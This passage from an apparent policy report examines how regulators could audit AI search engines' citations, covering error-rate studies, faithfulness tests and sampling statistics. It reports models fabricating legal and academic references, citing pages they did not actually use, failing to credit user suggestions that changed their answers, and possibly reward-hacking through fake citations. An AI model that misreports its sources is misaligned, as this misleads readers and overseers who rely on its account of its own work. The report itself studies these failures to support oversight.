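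General-purpose chatbots still invent legal cases. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave ChatGPT models 92 requests to draft legal documents and looked up the citations in two legal databases. In GPT-5.1's drafts, 6.57% of citations led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The true error rate is probably higher, since the researchers did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments.

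Rao and colleagues have newer evidence on medicine than SourceCheckup, but it covers only whether links work. They used expert questions in 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate in mathematics was 4.0%. These rates include both stale and invented links, but a patient can't check a missing page in either case. Because rates vary by subject, a provider's average could hide a poor record in the field where errors do the most harm.

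### Why the rates cannot be compared

Every row of the table gives a failure rate, so the support scores from the research agents are converted to rates of non-support, and the accuracy scores from the legal surveys to rates of inaccuracy.

| Audit | Questions | Products | Unit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 30 news questions | Four free assistants, mid-2025 | Answer | A significant sourcing issue | 31% (15–72% by assistant) |
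| Oumi, as reported by The Decoder | 4,326 short factual searches | Google AI Overviews with Gemini 3 | Correct answer | Links that do not fully back it | 56% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research questions from a set of 130 | 11 commercial models in one research agent | Sentence and citation | Facts contradicted, missing or uncertain | 23–61% |
| Rao and colleagues | 100 research questions | Ten models and agents, mostly from 2025 | Link | A dead link with no archived copy | 3–13% |
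| Magesh and colleagues, as reported by *Commit or Abstain?* | Legal research questions | Commercial legal tools | Query | A hallucination | 17–33% |
| Afane and colleagues | 1,647 yes-or-no questions on state law | Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI | Answer | A wrong answer | 42% and 36% |
| Liu, Stammbach and Henderson | 92 requests for legal documents | GPT-5.1 | Case citation | No such case, or the wrong name | 6.57% |
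| Al Kalbani and colleagues | One quotation from each of 102 supplied articles | Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, 2026 | Quotation | Altered wording | 0%, 0% and 7% |

Two error rates for the same product can differ greatly if one is measured per answer and the other per citation. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers with ten citations each, and 60 of the 1,000 citations fail. The failure rate per citation is 6%. If every failure is in a different answer, 60% of answers contain one, but if the failures are all in six answers, only 6% do. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the failures are distributed across answers.

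The reported error rate depends just as much on how severe an issue must be to count. The EBU found a significant issue in 45% of answers, or 81% when minor issues are included. A critic and a provider could therefore cite very different but accurate figures from the same audit.

Error rates also depend on the questions asked. In the EBU's test, 14% of the assistants' answers about where Elon Musk was born had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the recent earthquake in Myanmar. An auditor could therefore raise or lower a product's score by changing how many questions are about developing stories.

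Auditors also have to decide what counts as a citation. In one answer about the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of the citations on four Chinese platforms never appeared in the body of the answer. Counting these unused sources may make a platform's citation precision look very poor, but ignoring them lets a provider pad its source list without penalty.

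A product's name alone may not show whether an auditor tested the app or the website. Zhen and colleagues put the same 614 questions to each platform's app and website. Only about half of the sources matched, even when they counted different pages from the same site as a match. An audit of a platform's website might therefore be a poor guide to what people see on their phones.

These differences make it risky to draw a trend from separate studies. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four AI search engines and found that 74.5% of citations supported their sentences. The range of 39–77% for research agents in 2026 is not good evidence that citations have become worse, because the later test applied a stricter standard to a harder task. The 2023 raters judged much shorter answers and gave credit to sources that supported a sentence only in combination.

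### Whether citations are improving

Repeating the same test on a newer version is a better guide. Researchers have done this several times, and the results are mixed.

The BBC rated 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from mid-2025, and the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. That drop is probably too large to be chance, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. Significant sourcing issues became less common for three of the assistants, most of all for Copilot, whose rate fell from 27% to 10%. Gemini's rate stayed at about 47%. However, the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison can't separate the effect of switching versions from change over time.

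Among correct answers from Google's AI Overviews, the share that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56% between October and February, even though The Decoder reports that overall accuracy improved. One possible reason is that an upgraded model can answer more questions from its training and relies less on the pages it retrieves.

The rate of invented references has not fallen steadily. In one test of legal drafting, about 25% of citations from GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so the number of false citations a court receives could grow even if the rate stayed the same.

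*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found a similar split in the share of academic references that models fabricated. That share fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with its successor, GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Anthropic's small Haiku model.

Changes in error rates may partly reflect how often a model declines to answer. In NewsGuard's tests of news topics, which the EBU cites, chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later. NewsGuard saw this as one cause of a rise in false information over the same period. An audit should therefore report refusals alongside errors.

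The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025 or early 2026, and later ones may do better. But the comparisons give regulators no reason to assume that citation errors will disappear as models improve, and a result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next.

### The quality of the cited sources

An accurate citation can still lead to a poor source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined one aspect of source quality, whether AI had written the cited pages. They put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary web interface, and collected 26,266 different sources. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these, which they checked with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing.

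Pangram classed about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. Copilot cited such pages most often, at 27.8% of its sources, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. AI-generated pages were most common in answers about the environment.

The overall figure is probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 texts of known origin, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Some of those articles may have had human authors, so the true miss rate is uncertain. The overall figure also excludes pages that Pangram rated only as "possibly" AI-generated.

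An AI-written page may be accurate, and a person may have checked it carefully, but it may also repeat another model's mistake. A reader who follows the link would then find the error apparently confirmed. Publishers also worry that a chatbot can accurately cite a machine-made rewrite of a newspaper's reporting without giving the newspaper any credit.

Other audits found more familiar kinds of weak sources. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources that AI Overviews cited. In the EBU's study, Perplexity presented claims from satire without identifying them as satire, and Gemini supported an answer about Chinese exports with an eBay listing. Radio-Canada, one of the broadcasters in the study, calculated that 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT gave it came from Wikipedia. This may reflect limited access to news content more than how ChatGPT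 selects sources, since several Canadian news organisations are suing OpenAI over copyright.

A regulator should record source quality separately from citation accuracy. Paragraph 8 of the UK rule does not require Google to use good sources. If an AI Overview took a claim from a Facebook post and linked to that post, the attribution would be accurate even if the post was a poor source.

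## Checking that the model used the source it cites

The citation to the lecture notes in the grapefruit answer passes both earlier checks, although the model wrote the sentence from memory. To detect this, a tester has to change what the model reads or examine the model's internals.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest early account of the problem in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper that set three conditions for a faithful citation. They call the fault post-rationalisation and suggest that the model may find a matching document just by comparing words. A model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. A support check would reject the nightlife citation but accept the other, even though the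 model relied on neither document.

### Planting words in a passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a phrase the model had cited, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and pasted it into a document that did not support the claim. One such document was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Then they asked the question again.

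The model cited the doctored document for the same phrase in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated question, and in 57% when the document was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited. Both figures exclude the cases, about a third, in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. They measure how often the model cited a doctored document, so they do not show that 57% of its ordinary citations were unfaithful.

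Khan and Bhuyan's Heath Ledger experiment repeated this test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Four planted words moved the citation to a previously uncited passage in 9–15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents built from the same model and trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planting any words, and any regulator that uses the test should do the same. When they planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. It did so 100% of the time with no planted words, so the 79–90% rate is not by itself evidence against the model.

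### Changing a fact in the passage

A more direct test is to change a fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this in four steps:

1. They asked a question and found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages, including the titles.
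3. They asked the question again.
4. If the model gave the false number, they classed the claim as coming from the passages. If it gave the original number, they classed the claim as coming from memory.

In one test, researchers changed passages about the Seljuk Empire to say that it began in 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the original date, but cited two of the altered passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated that date and cited them. The iPhone answer is plainly wrong, but its citation correctly identifies where the date came from.

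They ran the main test on six open models, with 800 factual questions each and passages from Wikipedia.

| Model | Claims answered from memory | Memory claims that carried a citation | Passage claims that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
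| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The four models larger than 1.5 billion attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Whether a claim had a citation was therefore almost no help in determining whether the model had used the passages.

Larger Qwen models generally relied more on memory. But Llama-3.1-8B did so about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so size is not the only factor. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger commercial systems.

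The rates also depend heavily on how much the testers change the number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was off by 2–5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120–200 years. A model that rejects an impossible date may be responding reasonably, so Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest change the best guide. Their first version of the test left the original number in some passage titles, where the model could read it, and this more than doubled the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, to 18.7%. A provider accused on the basis of such a test would have good reason to inspect every altered page.

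Some models detect the alteration. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false number and the true one, and wrote that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

More capable models may be even harder to test this way. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a Claude Sonnet model reported what a document claimed only 66.7% of the time when the claim conflicted with its own position. When it reasoned first, it often treated the document as a parody or thought experiment. The altered-value test would not distinguish a model that read an altered page closely and rejected it from one that ignored the page.

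The test also requires a number that can be changed. About 70% of answers in the main question set had a suitable number, compared with 17% and 22% in two other sets, one of which asked for long explanations. The grapefruit sentence about the enzyme has no number, so this version of the test could not assess it.

### Why cheaper checks miss the problem

Asking every question twice is slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a way to identify claims the model made from memory without asking again. They scored each method by how often it ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

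The standard support check, an entailment model, scored 0.45–0.55. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer, so the page does support the claim. That explanation fits ordinary answers but doesn't fully fit their test. They had removed the correct number from every passage, so a careful reader would have seen that the passages did not support the claims from memory. The entailment model probably scored poorly in part because it failed to detect the changed numbers.

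The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79 on average. This is still too weak for enforcement, because at best 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory. A regulator that acted on 100 flags would wrongly accuse the provider at least 55 times.

The underlying difficulty is that these methods detect what a model can answer from memory, which is different from what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested facts without any passages, but when given altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. It was more likely to rely on memory for facts it could already produce, but it still usually followed the passages.

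### Removing passages

Another approach is to remove a passage and measure how much the probability of the model's sentence changes. Suppose a model given five passages assigns its sentence about the enzyme a probability of 0.60. The probability falls to 0.20 without one textbook page, but only to 0.58 without the lecture notes. So the textbook page contributed a lot to the sentence and the notes almost nothing.

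ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) extends this idea. It repeatedly removes random parts of the supplied text, records how the model's probability of generating the statement changes each time, and fits a simple formula that gives each piece of text a weight. The formula assumes that only a few pieces matter. Scoring one statement takes between 32 and 256 extra runs of the model.

Removing a source to see whether the output changes works poorly when sources overlap. If the textbook page and the lecture notes both explain the enzyme, the model can still write the sentence after either one is removed. Both would then seem unimportant, although the model may have relied on them. If the model learned the fact during training, it may not need either source.

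Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, using 64 random removals for each claim. It scored 0.507 at identifying whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages, no better than chance. The test included only 35 claims from memory, and ContextCite was not built for this task. It measures how much a passage raises the probability of a statement, and a passage can do that even when the model would have made the statement anyway. A rule that used the term "contribution" would have to define whether a source contributes by making a statement more likely or only if the model would not have made the statement without it.

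### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal workings might show whether its answer and its citation come from separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, using a method called activation patching. They gave the model the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, a piece at a time, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

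In one example, the question was what the capital of Uganda is. An early part of the model marked "Uganda" as a name that appeared in both the document and the question, and this mark strongly affected whether the model cited the document. Changing the signal at that one word could restore or stop the citation, although the wording of the question was the same in both runs. The signal for the answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

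Van Dort and Heuss could also control the model's citations. Strengthening the parts they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening the most important ones removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. This is good evidence that those parts help produce citations. It does not show that any particular citation is unfaithful, because the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers and so could not compare that with how it produced its citations. They also worked mostly with one document at a time, while a commercial search tool may read dozens of pages.

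Studies like this can explain why a model might cite a page that merely mentions the same names as the question, but they do not yet give regulators a test to apply to a live product.

### Tracing an answer to training data

The tests so far concern documents the system retrieved. When a model answers without retrieving anything, the credit arguably belongs to a source in its training data, and that source is much harder to identify.

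OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned the fact from the matching page, since thousands of other pages may state the same fact in different words.

Influence methods estimate how an answer would have changed if the developer had left a given document out of training. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so these methods use approximations. Using them requires access to both the model and its training data, which few commercial developers release.

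A model could in principle name its own training sources. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this without retrieval. GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations matched the papers the questions came from. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23% of its citations supported its claims, perhaps because Wikipedia titles are easy to guess. GPT-4.1 was at some disadvantage in the comparison because the researchers could not restrict it to a list of valid titles, as they did with their own models.

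The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to link facts to document titles. On questions about fictional documents, 24% of its citations named the right document, compared with 2% after simpler training. Because the documents were fictional and new, the model could hardly have learned those facts anywhere else, so a correct citation is good evidence of where the answer came from. But about three-quarters of the citations were still wrong, even though they had designed the training for this purpose. For a fact that appears all over the web, there may be no single right document to name.

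### What access each test needs

| Test | What the tester needs | Who could run it on a commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Plant words or change a fact | Control over the passages the model reads | The provider, or an outsider using a developer interface that accepts documents |
| Remove passages and compare the answers | The same control, and several reruns per passage | The provider, or an outsider using the same kind of interface |
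| Remove passages and compare probabilities, as ContextCite does | The same control, plus the probability of each word | The provider |
| Examine the model's workings | The model itself and its internal signals | The provider |
| Match an answer to training text | A searchable copy of the training data | The provider |
| Estimate the influence of training documents | The model, its training data and a lot of computing power | The provider |

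Open models are easier to study because anyone can run them, but tracing their answers to training data also requires the developer to publish that data.

An outsider who supplies documents through a developer interface tests the model, not the finished product, which may use different instructions and retrieve its own pages. Outsiders cannot edit the pages that a live search engine reads. A publisher could run the test by altering its own page, but it would have to publish a false fact, which few hospitals would do in a leaflet.

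A regulator would therefore need the provider either to run most of these tests or to give inspectors a copy of the system in which they could change the retrieved pages. The tests need not take much computing. If each answer has five passages and the tester reruns the system four times with each passage removed, testing 400 answers would take 8,000 reruns.

### Evidence on the largest systems

The best evidence on recent commercial models concerns suggestions from users, not retrieved pages. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven leading models 1,708 questions, each accompanied by an answer that the user tentatively suggested. The models had to end each response by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They concluded that the suggestion had changed a model's answer if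 the model adopted the suggested answer at first but gave it no more than once in the four reruns.

Nine of the eleven models credited the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it changed the answer. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.5 did better, at 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that made no difference. Suggestions seldom changed an answer, so some of these rates are based on few cases (126 for Claude Opus 5.5).

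Models may treat web pages differently from users' suggestions. Zhou and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions. The model made the opposite mistake and credited passages that had not affected its answer. This is closer to what Abbas and colleagues found with citations. Neither result supports relying on a model's own account of what it used, which would otherwise be the easiest test.

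Studies of live products have had to rely on indirect signs that a model used a source. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, compared the answers of ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity with the pages they cited. Each page's score, from 0 to 1, is higher if the answer refers to the page early and often and shares its wording. ChatGPT cited about 7 pages per question, with an average score of 0.27. Google cited 12 and Perplexity 16, and both averaged about 0.06.

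Low scores may help an enforcer find links that add little to an answer, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a high score does not prove that the model used the source. The lecture notes on grapefruit would score high because their wording matched the answer, while a page that the model used but thoroughly reworded might score low.

Some published "faithfulness" scores measure whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether the model used that text. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a citation faithfulness score of this kind, 0.417 for GPT-5.5 on scientific questions, and takes it as a sign that the model relied little on the text it cited, which the score does not measure.

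None of these studies measures how often a leading commercial search product cites pages it did not use. The rates of 1–16% in *Cited but Unused* come from small open models answering factual questions, so a regulator should not apply them to Google or ChatGPT.

### Whether unfaithful citations make a mandate unenforceable

A critic could argue that attribution rules are unenforceable. Attribution is meant to connect an answer with the work behind it, but outsiders cannot see which work that was, and the provider often can't tell either. On this view, nobody can prove that a citation names the wrong work.

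This is a strong argument against a duty to credit or pay for the sources a model used. Suppose a provider pays publishers one penny per citation and shows 10 million citations in a month, so it pays £100,000. If 8% of the cited statements came from the model's memory, about £8,000 would go to publishers whose pages contributed nothing to those statements. The provider could estimate that total by testing a sample, but it could not reliably identify which payments were undeserved, because the best detectors are wrong in most cases they flag.

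The errors might not even out among publishers, either. If models cite pages partly because names match, pages that repeat the names in common questions will get more than their share of citations. Payment would also give publishers a reason to plant words that attract citations, as Khan and Bhuyan did. Publishers could guess the likely wording of answers to common questions, even though they can't see the answers in advance.

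The law could avoid the problem by basing credit on something a regulator can observe. For example, a provider could owe credit to any page that its system retrieved and that supports the statement, whether or not the model relied on it. The regulator could check this from the provider's records and the page itself. The rule would sometimes credit a page that contributed nothing, and it would not credit people whose work the model learned from in training. But it would avoid the question that led the CMA to drop "significant contribution" from its draft. It would also work when five pages state the same fact and no test can determine which one the model used.

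The critic's argument is much weaker against a duty meant to let readers verify answers, because for that purpose it is usually enough that the cited page supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that a page lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim but did not produce it, but that seems wrong as a general rule. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer is independent corroboration if the model would have given that answer anyway, but adds no evidence if the model merely copied the suggestion. Similarly, a page that agrees with the answer a model would have given without it can count as a second piece of evidence, provided the model did not learn the fact from that page or a copy of it.

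Checking whether the cited source supports the answer also catches many of the harmful errors that occur when a model relies on its training data instead. Suppose a model gives an old maximum dose from its training data and cites a leaflet that now gives a lower one. A reader or regulator can catch the error without proving that the citation is unfaithful, because the leaflet contradicts the answer.

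Citing a source the model didn't use misleads readers about how the system reached its answer. A reader who sees a hospital's name after every sentence may reasonably think the system works from hospital guidance, and may trust the next answer without opening the link. Wallat and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations increased people's trust, though they say the effect of misleading citations still needs testing. The harm is likely to be greatest on disputed questions, where selective citation can hide contrary evidence.

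This reply justifies forbidding providers to misdescribe their citations, which is easier to enforce than requiring every citation to be faithful. A provider that labels its links "sources used for this answer" makes a claim about its system, and a regulator could require it to produce test results that support the claim. If the provider instead labels them "pages that support this answer", it claims only that the pages support the answer, which readers can check themselves.

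Wallat and colleagues go further and propose that systems name "model memory" as a source when they use it. This would help readers, but current models are poor at reporting what they relied on, so a regulator would need a way to check that the label was true before requiring it. For now, tests of whether a model used a source are better suited to comparing versions of a system, or checking a provider's general claims, than to proving that a particular citation breaks a rule.

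## Sampling a live system and setting a pass mark

A single bad citation proves only that a product can fail. To estimate how often it fails, a regulator has to check a sample that reflects what users see, and allow for chance and for mistakes by its own checkers. It then has to compare the result with a limit.

### Whose questions to ask

A random sample of the questions people actually asked is the most representative, because common questions then carry more weight than rare ones. Suppose 5% of a product's statements are about health, and 20% of those lack support, compared with 8% of the rest. The overall rate is 8.6%, but an audit that splits its sample evenly between health and everything else will get 14%. The even split gives a better estimate for health, so it is worth doing if the auditor reweights the two halves to match their actual shares before reporting a total.

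For a search engine, the auditor also has to sample from the searches that produce an AI answer. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries, 94.6% of complex questions taken from Reddit, and 17.4% of shopping searches.

Auditors should keep the original wording of the questions they sample. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in open models trained to act as assistants. An auditor who adds "please give sources" to every question may therefore measure a problem that most users never encounter.

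Naboulsi also fixed all 900 test questions in advance and published a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. A regulator could do the same, so that the provider couldn't prepare for the questions and the regulator could later prove it hadn't swapped them for harder ones.

### Answers that vary between runs, users and versions

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 consumer questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity up to ten times each. Two runs within a day shared on average only 32–43% of their combined sources, depending on product type. Runs on consecutive days overlapped about as much, so most of the variation came from the systems themselves rather than from changes on the web.

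The device also affects which sources an AI Overview cites. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice at the same time, the two AI Overviews shared 66% of their sources if the device and location were the same, and 55% if one search came from a phone and the other from a desktop computer. Changing the city made little difference.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) describes each response as "one draw from a distribution", so a provider can answer almost any complaint by pointing out that other users saw something else. That reply is fair when the complaint is about one response, but not when it is about the average error rate, which can be estimated from a random sample of responses in the same way that a poll estimates opinion.

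To estimate an overall error rate, asking 400 questions once is usually better than asking 50 questions eight times, because repeats of a question tend to fail together. Some researchers recommend asking each question seven or eight times, but *Ask Again* (2026) notes that this advice is for measuring whether and how often a brand or source appears. Repeats are useful when the dispute is about one question. If a hospital complains that a chatbot misquotes its leaflet, and the error appears in three runs out of ten, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) sensibly advises repeating until the interval is narrow enough for the decision. The regulator should choose that width beforehand, because an auditor who stops as soon as the figures show a breach will find too many breaches.

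Products also change during an audit. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that AI Overviews collected at two different times had 18% of their links in common, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. Error rates can change too. After the upgrade to Gemini 3, more of Google's correct answers lacked full support. A finding about the CMA's second reporting period, the six months to 3 June 2027, should rest on answers collected every week, with separate figures before and after any major update.

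### What to record

The provider can contest a result only if it can see how the regulator reached it. For each answer, the regulator should record the exact question, the time, the device and location, whether the user was signed in, and the product version if known. It should also keep a screenshot, a copy of every cited page, and each checker's verdict with the passage the checker relied on. Oumi kept much of this in its audit of AI Overviews, taking screenshots of the answers and links and saving text from the cited sites.

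Oumi also repeated a search several times if no AI Overview appeared. This is a practical way to get more answers, but it gives extra weight to questions that rarely produce an Overview. An auditor who does this should log the number of attempts so that others can check whether repeating searches changed the result.

Regulators also need to track the accuracy of their checking tools. Naboulsi checked references with a language model that searched the web, and the model became worse at confirming real works during the study, so some of the reported fabrication rates are too high. A regulator could detect this kind of decline by testing its checking model every week on the same set of cases with known answers.

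### Outside audits and the provider's logs

An outsider can see what a user would see and does not have to trust the provider to select the answers. Automated collection seems to give a fair picture of Google. Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 searches through a collection service and in a signed-in browser, and the AI Overviews' sources matched as closely as they did between two automated runs. But they used one person's laptop, so the result may not hold for users with very different histories. An outsider also has to guess which questions people ask, and a provider that recognised the audit's traffic could give it better answers.

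The provider's logs contain the questions people really asked, including private information. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, a US court weighed the need for such logs against users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that news organisations and other plaintiffs first sought 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations OpenAI held, then accepted 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later offered to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. The court ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The court considered the smaller volume, the removal of personal details and a protective order enough to protect users.

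OpenAI called the demand an overreach that put users' privacy at risk, and said it had offered targeted searches and summary data instead. Neither would let a regulator measure an error rate. If a search returned 300 bad citations, the regulator wouldn't know whether they came from 1,000 answers or a million, and would have to trust the provider's search to find them all.

Even a random sample can miss much of a product's use. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million ChatGPT conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and developer accounts. Citations in old logs are also hard to check because the cited pages may have changed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that log analysis still lacks a standardised approach.

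A citation audit needs far fewer conversations than a copyright case. The provider could draw 2,000 recent questions using random numbers from the regulator, and remove the personal details. Auditors could then put those questions to the live product. The questions would be a realistic mix, the provider would not select the answers, and nobody outside the company would need to read a user's full conversation. Removing details such as a rare illness could change a question, or might still not hide who asked it, so the regulator should record how many questions it had to drop.

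### From a sample to a finding

Suppose human raters check 400 statements and find that 40 (10%) have no support. If the statements are independent, the usual 95% interval is:

10% ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = about 7.1% to 12.9%

With a limit of 7%, this shows a breach, though only by a fraction of a point.

Now suppose the 400 statements came from 50 answers with eight statements each. Statements in the same answer often fail together, for example because they all cite the same irrelevant page, so 400 of them carry less information than 400 from separate answers. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

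design effect = 1 + correlation × (statements per answer − 1)

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4. The sample is equivalent to about 167 independent statements, and the interval widens to about 5.4–14.6%. The same 40 failures no longer show a breach, but they don't show compliance either, since the true rate could be twice the limit.

If the failure rate stayed at 10%, the regulator would need about 116 answers of that length to raise the lower end of the interval back above 7%. Collecting more answers and checking less of each would take less work. Two statements from each of 200 answers would give an interval of 6.8% to 13.2%, and one from each of 400 would restore the original interval, with no more reading than before. If answers differ in length, the auditor has to give longer ones more weight.

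In practice the regulator would calculate the correlation from its own data, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for doing this directly from the scores. Even adjusted intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few answers. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, which the example only just meets, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard formulas for samples below a few hundred.

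### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The correction for false alarms in reference-checking software also works for an automatic judge, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it. Here sensitivity is the share of unsupported statements that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported statements that it passes:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

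Suppose the judge flags 15% of statements as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92. The true rate is (0.15 − 0.08) ÷ (0.85 − 0.08), or about 9.1%. Out of 1,000 statements, the judge would correctly flag 77 of the 91 that lack support and wrongly flag 73 of the other 909. A provider held to a 10% limit would therefore fail by a wide margin on the raw figure, even though its true rate is just under the limit.

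The regulator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from statements that people have also checked, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people read 1,100 random statements and find 100 without support. If the statements are treated as independent, these readings alone give an interval of about 7.4% to 10.8% for the unsupported share. If the regulator instead uses the readings only to measure the judge's mistakes, and the judge then grades 10,000 new statements, Lee and colleagues' method gives about 6.8% to 11.4%. The regulator could therefore show a breach of a 7% limit from the human readings alone, but not from the larger machine-graded sample.

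An LLM judge is most worth using when the regulator can reuse the same human readings across many audits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says this is possible in principle, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on each model's answers. That is a strong assumption because judges behave so differently on different kinds of material. Judges are therefore better suited to continuous monitoring, while human readings are a better basis for a finding of breach.

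The correction becomes unreliable if the judge is poor. As sensitivity and specificity fall, the formula's denominator shrinks, which magnifies small errors. With the judge in the example, a flagged rate of 5% would give an estimated true rate below zero, a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing, and notes that without human checks, this result puts no upper bound on the true rate.

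*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for both grouped data and errors by an AI judge. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers were similar. It redrew the 82 papers at random 10,000 times, along with values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity within their margins of error, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results. A citation audit could do the same with answers in place of papers.

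### Choosing the pass mark

The present UK rule requires only reasonable steps, so falling below a pass mark could only trigger an investigation. A future rule could make the pass mark binding. Either way, the regulator has to decide what to base it on.

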